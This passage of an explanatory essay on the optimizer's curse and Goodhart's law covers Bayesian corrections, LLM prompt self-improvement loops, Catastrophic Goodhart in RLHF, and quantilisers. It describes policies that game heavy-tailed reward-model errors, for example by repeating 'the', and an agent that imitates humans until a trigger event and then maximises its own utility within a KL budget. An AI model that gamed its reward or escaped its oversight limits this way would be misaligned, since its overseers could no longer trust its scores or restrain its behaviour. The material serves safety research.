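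This moves every estimate towards m, and noisier estimates move further. In the example with one known option worth 1 and ten noisy ones worth 0, using a prior with mean 0 and the same variance as the noise halves the noisy options' estimates. The analyst then wrongly prefers one of them 21% of the time, down from 82%.

The adjusted estimate is the average true value of an option given all the data. The same data determine which option the agent chooses, so knowing that an option was chosen adds no information. The chosen option's adjusted estimate is therefore still right on average, however many options there were. This holds only if the prior and the assumptions about noise are right.

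For failure rates, a convenient prior is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has the same effect as a record of a failures and b successes from before the tests began. After k failures in n tests, the adjusted estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 999) has a mean of one in 1,000, which is the true rate for the thousand maintenance actions. For an action with no failures in 1,000 tests, it gives an estimate of one in 2,000, which is far better than zero but still half the true rate.

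The prior has the right mean but is too wide. Under Beta(1, 999), the actions differ widely in risk, so a clean record is partly evidence of a safer action. In fact all the actions are equally risky and the clean records are luck. A narrower prior with the same mean, Beta(10, 9,990), gives an estimate of one in 1,100. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives one in 1,002, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence, because it would give the same answer if every action were a hundred times safer.

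### Does anyone have the right prior?

Christian Smith, writing about how donors compare charities, objected that the Bayesian correction often needs a prior that nobody has. He argued that when people understand their uncertainty poorly, a precise prior is largely made up, and calculating with it can give false confidence.

One reply is that taking the estimates at face value also assumes a prior. In the formula for normal errors, that prior has an infinite τ², which treats enormous values as no less plausible than ordinary ones. People rarely believe this. So refusing to choose a prior is no safer, though this argument doesn't provide a good one.

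When there are many comparable options, the data can help to provide a prior. If the failure rates of the thousand actions varied as in Beta(1, 999), about 500 actions would have a clean record, not 368. The difference is about eight times what chance would usually produce, so the company could tell that this prior is too wide. Estimating the spread of the options along with their values is called hierarchical Bayes, and *The optimizer's curse* notes that both the 2006 and 2007 papers used it. But it helps little with a single new storage engine, or with a thousand actions that have all passed every test.

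A rough prior can also be accurate enough for the decision. If the agent estimates a failure rate of one in 2,000, the expected loss is 5,000 units against a saving of 100, so it rejects the action. The true rate would lead to the same choice, because both rates are above the break-even rate of one in 100,000.

Abram Demski raised a more basic problem in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. Demski argued that Bayesian estimates escape this only if they are calibrated, and theory guarantees calibration only under the realizability assumption from the first section. If all the agent's hypotheses are wrong, an optimiser may still find the options for which their weighted average is wrong.

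The straight-line example illustrates his point. Suppose a Bayesian agent considers only straight lines through the origin, with normal errors. As data accumulate, it becomes certain that the slope is 99.5, and its adjusted estimate for t = 1 approaches 99.5. The correction then has no effect, because the agent sees no remaining uncertainty.

The two towns show a different limitation. Ridge regression gives the same answer as a Bayesian model with a normal prior centred on zero for each coefficient. Under this prior, two explanations of the data from B are equally likely, that x matters equally in both towns or that it matters only in B. Sending refugees with negative x to A gains nothing in the first case and about 0.4b in the second. The model predicts the average, 0.2b, which is wrong in both cases.

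Christian Smith's objection has reasonable answers when there are many similar options with some recorded failures. Demski's objection is harder to answer, because the correction accounts for noise the agent knows about but not for possibilities the agent's model leaves out.

### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

Another approach changes how the optimiser chooses. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) proposed choosing a policy based on both its predicted improvement and how clearly a later test on separate data is likely to confirm it.

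The test uses inverse probability weighting, so its estimates are most precise for policies that resemble the one that produced the data. The method starts from that original policy and, with one treatment and a control, changes each person's chance of treatment in proportion to the predicted effect divided by the variance of the test's estimate of it, until the chance reaches 0 or 1. The chance changes most for people whose effect is large and easy to measure. For most others, the policy still chooses partly at random.

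The researchers tried this on an experiment in which 680,000 pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They trained a model on about 475,000 patients and kept about 203,000 for testing. The model predicted that sending each patient the best message for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On the test patients, the estimated increase was 3.5% and not statistically significant.

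The new method's estimated increase was also about 3.5%, but it was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious version gained about half as much and was significant at the 99% level. In simulated refugee data with a small real benefit from matching people to places, again only the new method's estimated gain was significant. When there was no real benefit, the new method found no significant improvement.

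In the vaccination data, the method provided stronger evidence of a gain, but the gain was about the same size. The model's predictions for the method's policies were still far too high. The method's protection comes from the separate test and from staying closer to the policy that produced the data.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems now choose changes to themselves in a similar way. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a language model writes four new versions of its instructions and tries each on a small set of questions. The best version replaces the current one if it scores higher. The loop then repeats, usually with the same questions. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 questions that the loop never used.

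For the best of K versions tested on fresh questions, their model gives an average overestimate of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a group of versions, h² is the share of the variance in those gains due to real differences, and κ is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For four versions, κ is 1.03. If the versions are equally good, h² is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier case of worthless options.

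Even a single candidate can look better than it is, because the loop keeps only changes that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by an amount e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overestimates the change by 1.53e on average, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53e even though accuracy fell by e. Harmful changes were common in the experiments. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model.

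Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main study in advance. The study used small Qwen models on classification and mathematics tasks. When the loops used 16 questions to choose among versions, their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on questions not used for choosing. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

They found similar overestimates with a newer model that started from good instructions, and with GEPA, a published program for improving instructions. The tasks in the table are TREC (classifying questions), Banking77 (classifying bank customers' requests) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

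| System and task | Questions used to choose | Apparent gain (points) | Gain on unused questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Newer model, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Newer model, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Newer model, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

The study also tested Bayesian corrections, which worked fairly well for estimating gains. With 16 questions, the winning versions' measured advantage over the other versions in their group was about 5 points too high on average. Adjusting it using the loop's own records reduced this error to 0.6 points.

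The correction did not help as a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Hu and Tang took a prior from earlier pilot runs and kept a change only if its adjusted gain was positive. With 16 questions, these loops ended 2.1 points below the ones that kept the best-scoring version, although that difference could be due to chance. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the shortfall was 5.7 points and statistically significant. This gives some support to Christian Smith's worry about poorly founded priors.

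Reusing the questions may partly explain this. A version that wins by luck keeps its inflated score, and later versions have to beat that score. The simple rule could therefore be more cautious than it appears, leaving less for a correction to improve. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. They studied only changes to instructions, with models of at most 27 billion parameters, and did not test agents or coding tasks.

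Fresh questions helped more than a better acceptance rule. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the measured gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting improvements of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

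## When the tail of the error decides the result

With the standard normal errors of the last section, the largest of a million errors averages 4.86. If the chance that an error exceeds t is instead 1/t² for every t of at least 1, the largest of a million averages about 1,770. How quickly large errors become rare can therefore matter more than the size of a typical error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this means for the training of language models. They write the proxy as

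U = V + X

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error in its score. (U is now the score of one output, not the expected utility of the first section.) Their setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train a language model to score highly on it. They also subtract a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model's errors stay small while the policy stays close to the base model. Whether the penalty achieves this depends on the tail of X.

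### Heavy and light tails

Let F̄(t) be the chance that a quantity exceeds t. Its distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0,

e^(at) × F̄(t) → ∞ as t → ∞

A tail is heavy when F̄(t) falls more slowly than any exponential. A 1/t² tail is heavy, and so is the tail of a lognormal quantity, whose logarithm is normal. Normal tails are light. An exponential tail, with F̄(t) = e^(−t), is also light, but it is the borderline case.

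The definition is equivalent to ln(1/F̄(t)) / t tending to zero, and this ratio is roughly the KL divergence needed per unit of increase in the average. Suppose a policy raises the chance of exceeding t to c/t. The extra cases each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/F̄(t)). For an exponential tail, this stays near c however large t is. For a normal tail, it grows with t, because ln(1/F̄(t)) is about t²/2. For a heavy tail, it shrinks towards zero, so the same gain requires less divergence as the policy shifts towards rarer and more extreme scores.

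### A high score for almost no divergence

Take an error with the 1/t² tail. It exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹², and when it does, it averages 2 million. Now suppose a policy makes all such outputs ten million times as likely, which raises their total probability to 10⁻⁵, and makes everything else very slightly less likely. The average error rises by about

10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20

and the divergence from the base model is

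10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁷) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015 nats

If the policy instead gives errors above a billion the same probability of 10⁻⁵, the average rises by 20,000 with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows more generally that, for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose divergence from the original is as small as you like.

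By contrast, raising the average of a standard normal quantity, which has light tails, by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so 0.00015 nats can raise it by at most about 0.017. Theorem 2 extends this to all light-tailed quantities: a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

Together, the two theorems give the paper's main result. If V is standard normal, the policy that gained 20 points of score cannot have gained more than 0.017 points of true value. This holds even if V and X are related, because the limit on V depends only on V's own tail and the divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name is a little too strong, because a normal V cannot fall by more than 0.017 points either, so optimisation barely changes true value. True value could fall much further if V had a heavy lower tail.

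Best-of-n selection can make an event at most n times as likely, so it can't produce this kind of policy at small budgets. Making an event ten million times as likely takes at least ten million draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 15 nats. A much smaller KL limit can still allow such an increase, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of each increase over the new policy's outputs, and the new policy still produces these outputs only once in 100,000 times.

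Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of scores to language models. The proof raises the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor, then sets the probability of each token so that the model produces texts with exactly the resulting probabilities. This works because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and because the reward depends only on the finished text. An agent in an unpredictable environment doesn't meet the first condition, since it cannot choose how the environment responds.

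### When light tails are enough

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, where X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. In this case, the average V of the optimal policy grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the policy therefore favours high V and high X separately. If both are also standard normal, a budget of 10 nats raises the average of each by 3.16. The policy does improve, but half of the 6.32 rise in the score is error, which is the optimiser's curse again.

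The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails. An exponentially distributed error is light-tailed by the paper's definition, but if β is less than or equal to the average error, the penalised score has no maximum, so no policy is optimal. The problem disappears if the tail falls faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does.

### Keeping only high scores

The results do not depend on the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as conditioning, which means drawing outputs from the base model and keeping only those that score above a threshold. This could describe an agent that picks at random among all the actions it considers good enough.

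By Theorem 5, when X and V are independent, the average V of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. The theorem also requires V to have a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than X, and X to be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential draws is very large, the cause is almost always one very large draw. Because V has the lighter tail, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and V need not be large.

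Theorem 6 covers errors for which exceeding t + 1 becomes negligibly rare compared with exceeding t as t grows. An output with one more unit of V needs one unit less of error to pass the threshold, so as the threshold rises, it becomes overwhelmingly more likely to pass than an output without it. If V has no upper limit, the average V of the outputs that pass therefore grows without limit.

Here is how the average V changes when V is standard normal:

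| Outputs kept | Standard normal error | Error with a 1/t² tail |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| Score above 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |
| Score above 100 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a low threshold raises true value somewhat, but a higher one undoes the gain. Someone who tested only thresholds up to 3 would see true value and score rising together in both columns.

An exponential error falls between the two theorems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed it for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the outputs that pass increases at first and then stays level, because needing one unit less of error to pass multiplies an output's chance of passing by the same factor, however high the threshold is. With a power-law error, they found that the average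 rises and then falls, as in the table.

Best-of-n selection gave similar results in a simulation by Kwa and colleagues, who drew up to 65,536 options and repeated each search 100 times. When the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of the true value twice as large. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen option kept rising with n. With lognormal errors and two kinds of power-law error, it usually peaked at around 100 or 1,000 draws and then declined. With the heaviest-tailed error they tried, which has infinite variance, selection barely helped.

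### If the error depends on the value

The favourable results assume independence, which real errors probably lack. For example, a reward model that overrates flattering answers makes its largest errors on those answers. Kwa and colleagues concede that the assumption seems to fail in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog summary of the work, they call it the weakest part of their earlier version. The bad policies in Theorems 1 to 3 exist even without independence, so the negative result is more robust than the positive one. Kwa and colleagues add in the summary that they can guarantee nothing when V itself is heavy-tailed. In that case a small divergence no longer limits V, which could rise along with the score.

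Weakening the assumption is difficult. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with variance 4. The score is right on average at every level of V, and the error is light-tailed. But a score of 10 requires either a V of 10, which is ten standard deviations from the mean, or a V near 1 and an error of 9, which is only four and a half standard deviations from the mean. Almost every output with such a score is of the second kind, so the average V levels off as the score rises. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because outputs with V near 1 need a smaller error to reach the same score.

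*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies two kinds of dependence between value and error. If the two are correlated and normally distributed, and value varies more than error, raising the selection threshold still raises the average value without limit. In the other case, value is exponentially distributed and error is heavy-tailed, with the largest errors on the least valuable options. Raising the threshold then drives the average value to its minimum, which is worse than not selecting at all. The average falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of the usual pattern, so the tail alone does not determine how bad the result is.

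El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest where the true value is very negative. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass it falls without limit. An auditor who checked only the error's mean and variance at each true value would find nothing wrong.

Dependence may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier experiments. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that training too hard against small reward models lowered the true quality of outputs, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They also mention other possibilities, including heavy-tailed errors in the reward models that OpenAI used.

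### Do reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and one based on Pythia (1.4 billion). Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's rewards for the Llama texts. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous, with a tail somewhat heavier than normal. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

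Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama's chance of writing it was about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of reward. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of Llama's texts, and would gain far more reward.

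This is good evidence against an easy exploit of the kind in Theorem 1, at least for that model. It isn't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and more probable ones might score as highly. Light-tailed rewards also don't guarantee light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error could cancel a heavy-tailed true value, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely.

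Measurements of tails can easily mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is positive for power-law tails (0.5 for a 1/t² tail) and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to one model seemed to raise its index by 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Scores between 0 and 1 also falsely suggested heavy tails. Their indices were around 1 but fell to about zero after a change of scale. Zhou notes that the 2024 tests included no formal fit of the tail and no check that the result was stable across thresholds, but finds their conclusion consistent with the toxicity results.

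However, a tail index of zero would not rule out catastrophic Goodhart, because lognormal distributions also have an index of zero and are heavy-tailed in the sense Theorem 1 requires.

In a later study of RLHF, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising rewards to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of outputs, so best-of-n selection would choose the same ones. But training on the altered rewards with a KL penalty first raised and then sharply lowered the score from a stronger reward model used as the judge. This pattern did not appear with the original rewards.

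The decline also largely disappeared when they replaced KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The policy from the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence bounds the gain in score, but only for tails lighter than any power law.

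Using a reward model released in 2025, they also found that heavier tails can appear once a policy learns to exploit it. A tail that is light on the base model's outputs may therefore be heavier on the outputs the policy produces later in training.

### Bounded scores

A bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed, so bounding the score removes the effect in its extreme form. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can change the average by at most 0.009. Every language model's reward is technically bounded, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues argue that a reward can still be heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve up to its maximum.

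Developers can also bound the reward by clipping it. This is harmless if the extreme scores are only errors, but it distorts the goal if extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped. Similarly, if the company in the first section clips its database agent's losses at 1,000 units, a rebuild that destroys the data once in 10,000 runs appears to be worth 99.9 units, when its true value is −900.

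Even when rewards are bounded, the share of responses that score close to the maximum affects how far an optimiser can safely trust the score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies ways of choosing among a model's responses when rewards cannot exceed 1, and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to 1.

### Would training find the bad policies?

The theorems prove that bad policies exist near the base model, but not that training will reach them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect both the reward and the divergence to grow under an ordinary KL penalty, so the true value could grow too.

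In practice, the policy in the worked example would also be very hard to find by chance. Reinforcement learning reinforces outputs that the policy being trained has produced, and an output with a probability of 10⁻¹² has only about one chance in a thousand of appearing even once in a billion samples.

Kwa and colleagues argue that the danger is greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as is common. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it games the score and how extreme the gaming is. Suppose gaming already adds 20,000 points to the average score and quality adds 1. Halving the frequency of gaming would lower the average score by 10,000 points, while giving up all the quality would lower it by only 1. If training has to reduce divergence somewhere, it will therefore reduce quality first.

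They tested this by training a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They used one reward model's score as the true value and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that grew with the number of times "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the penalty automatically, aiming to keep the divergence near a target. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses repeated "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

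The experiment shows how training can reach very rare outputs. The base model would almost never write a page full of "the", but it often writes a sentence with one extra "the", and each one added raised the score. Kwa and colleagues caution that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

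## Limiting how far an optimiser departs from trusted behaviour

A policy can stay within a small KL limit even if it makes a few events millions of times as likely. A cap on the factor by which any event's probability can rise would prevent this. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed an agent with such a cap and called it a quantiliser. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

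A quantiliser needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a trusted engineer would choose each maintenance plan. It ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the engineer. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the highest-rated plan that the engineer has any chance of choosing.

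Quantilisation is a precise version of satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that an agent could meet its target by building a maximiser and handing it the work. A quantiliser will rarely do this if the people whose behaviour its base distribution models rarely would.

### The 1/q limit

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The top actions have a total base probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes them sum to 1. Q(a) is therefore D(a)/q for the top actions and zero for the others. (An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q.)

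Now let h(a) be the probability that action a causes some harm. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

Σₐ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ D(a) h(a)

So no event becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If the engineer's plans destroy the data once in a million jobs, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 destroys it at most once in 10,000 jobs. Best-of-n selection has the same limit when n = 1/q. Both limits hold however wrong the value estimates are, and nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

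The same argument applies to average losses. If the value estimates leave out a loss that averages k under the base distribution, that loss averages at most k/q under the quantiliser. For the database, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million units gives k = 10, so with q = 0.01 the average loss could reach 1,000 units per job. That is ten times what the best plan saves, so q = 0.01 is much too small here.

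The best choice of q depends on how much the options differ. Suppose the savings from the engineer's plans vary normally with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the average hidden loss is 1 unit. The table compares each quantiliser's savings with the engineer's average:

| q | Extra savings | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
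| 0.2 | 14.0 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 100 | −73.3 |

Moderate selection does best because the savings rise slowly as q falls, while the possible loss rises in proportion to 1/q. If the plans differed less, plain imitation could be best.

Taylor also proved that no other policy offers a better guarantee in this setting. *When to use quantilization*, a post that restates her results, explains why. Suppose a policy makes some action t times as likely as under the base distribution. In the worst case, the entire hidden loss comes from that action, and the policy's average loss is kt. The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest proportional increase. For a given t, a policy gets the most value by giving the top-ranked actions t times their base probability until the total reaches 1, which makes it a quantiliser with q = 1/t.

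This is why an agent has no such protection if it subtracts a penalty for unusual actions from each action's score and then takes the action with the highest total. Such an agent always picks a single action. If an engineer would write a particular plan, word for word, once in a trillion jobs, an agent that always chooses that plan makes it a trillion times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens if the estimates also leave out benefits. Then k is a net figure that may combine large hidden losses with large hidden gains, and a quantiliser could multiply the losses and drop the gains. If the hidden gain of any action is at most c, the guarantee gets worse by up to (1 − q)c/q. If hidden gains and losses have no limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains do not, either imitation or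 full optimisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* describes unlimited gains and losses as the realistic case for an AI system with a fully general, autonomous task, which would restrict quantilisers to narrower work.

### Three ways to measure the departure

The cap on the largest increase and the KL penalty both use forms of Rényi divergence, which has a parameter called its order. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an agent that maximises its average score minus a penalty based on this divergence. At order 1, the divergence equals KL divergence, and the best policy reweights actions exponentially by score, as under the KL penalty in RLHF. At infinite order, it equals the logarithm of the largest increase, and the best policy is a quantiliser.

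Total variation distance, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this distance is a poor basis for a limit, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one. Moving 1% of the probability uses up the same distance wherever it goes, so the optimiser moves it to the behaviour with the highest score. Only the actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely, and those are the ones the limit was supposed to restrain.

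To compare the three measures, set each limit just loose enough to allow any quantiliser with q = 0.01. That means a largest increase of 100, a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, or a total variation distance of 0.99. Here is how probable some harm could become under each limit:

| Limit | Base probability one in a million | One in a trillion | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest increase | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | 0% |
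| KL divergence | 38% | 18% | 0% |
| Total variation distance | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation because a KL limit keeps anything impossible under the base policy impossible. The table shows this, but it also shows that a KL limit does little once the base probability is slightly above zero.

### Repeated choices and learned base distributions

The 1/q limit applies to one choice. Suppose an accident requires the same careless action on three days in a row, and the engineer takes it on 1% of days, independently. The engineer then causes the accident in one in a million three-day periods. If the careless action scores best, a quantiliser that chooses afresh each day with q = 0.01 takes it every day and always causes the accident. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum discussion, mentions this problem with correlated episodes, and MIRI's announcement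 says that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

Quantilising over whole three-day plans restores the limit, but it leaves less room to optimise each step. If a plan has 1,000 steps and the total increase in probability cannot exceed a factor of 100, the average increase per step is under half a percent. The limit also applies to good outcomes. If the engineer would think of a brilliant solution once in a billion jobs, the quantiliser finds it at most once in ten million jobs.

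A more serious difficulty is that nobody has the engineer's true distribution. In practice, the base distribution is a model trained to imitate people, and the quantiliser can multiply the model's probabilities, including any overestimates, by up to 1/q. Suppose engineers choose some odd plan once in a billion jobs, but the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times too high. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser may multiply that probability by another 100 and choose the plan once in 1,000 jobs, a million times as often as the engineers do.

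If the odd plans together hold more than a fraction q of the model's probability, the guarantee can fail completely. For example, a model may imitate engineers well by the usual measures while giving 3% of its probability to plans no engineer would choose. If those plans score highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses only from them. They might well score highest, because value estimates are also likely to be least accurate where data are scarce.

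Carey ran small experiments with imitated base distributions on three standard reinforcement learning tasks, giving the agents a flawed score in each. In a walking task, for example, the score measured how far the simulated body leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. The quantilisers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

In all three tasks, the quantilisers had better true performance than the agent trained to maximise the flawed score. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the walking task, at q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, a hill-driving problem and a pinball game, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. Carey suggests that the theorem's guarantee may have been compromised because the networks were trained on only a sample of human play and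 only approximated the quantiliser.

### Why a careful imitator cannot rule things out

Cohen and colleagues study agents with a KL limit, as in RLHF. They argue that better imitation is not the solution, at least if "better" means closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning.

The trusted policy τ is human behaviour, which people trust only to avoid the bad outcomes in question. The base policy β imitates τ, and the optimiser produces the proposed policy π. Training the imitator makes KL(τ ‖ β) small, and the limit keeps KL(π ‖ β) small, but the developers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small.

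The first two do not imply the third, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that makes two points close to each other if both are close to a third. Suppose engineers (τ) never delete the backups, while the imitator (β) and the proposed policy (π) both delete them in one job in 200. Then KL(π ‖ β) is zero and KL(τ ‖ β) is 0.005 nats, but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

In this example the agent deletes backups only rarely, but Theorem 1 of the paper shows that a modest KL budget can let an agent abandon human behaviour altogether. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computer program that could be generating the human's actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates these weights with Bayes' rule as it observes the human,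 and predicts the next action by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

The proof constructs a twin for every program. The twin behaves exactly like the original until an event E first happens, then switches to a policy that comes close to maximising the agent's utility function U. Writing the twin takes only Δ more bits than writing the original. These bits cover a description of E, a description of U, a number that sets how close to the maximum the policy must come, and fixed code for searching through policies.

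Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio. When E finally happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For any sequence of later actions,

imitator's probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) × near-optimal policy's probability

Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the near-optimal policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ × ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

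For a Δ of 30 bits, this is about 21 nats over the rest of the agent's life, however long that is. The divergence stays bounded because the imitator keeps learning. After a few actions that fit the twins and not the originals, the imitator shifts its weight to the twins and predicts more such actions. The optimiser can imitate humans with no divergence until E happens, then use up the 21 nats and maximise U from then on.

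Capping the factor by which any probability can increase would help here. If the twins have a billionth of the weight, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 that chooses among whole sequences of actions can raise that by a factor of at most 100, to one in ten million. A KL budget of 4.6 nats, the natural log of 100, would let it rise to about 25%.

### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data does not appear in the limit. More data matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so E has to be more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

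The proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches time T", and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. Some times with short descriptions also come soon enough to matter, because powers of two are simple and the next one always arrives before the elapsed time doubles. Identifying the power of two near a billion steps takes about 5 bits, and identifying the one near a billion billion takes about 6, plus a few bits in each case to mark where the description ends. A billion times as much data therefore adds only a bit or two to Δ.

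The argument matters only if near-maximal utility is bad for people, which Cohen and colleagues support with earlier theoretical work but do not prove in their paper. It also shows only that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it.

Another weakness is that Solomonoff induction counts a program's length but ignores its running time. The instruction "search all policies for a nearly optimal one" is short, but carrying it out could take longer than the age of the universe. A real network can do only limited computation for each prediction, so it can give weight to such a twin only if it can already plan that well. The theorem is therefore more informative about very capable imitators than about current ones. Cohen and colleagues accept that the algorithm is unrealistic, but they see it as a warning about machine learning systems as they become more careful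 and open-minded.

### A teacher who stops talking

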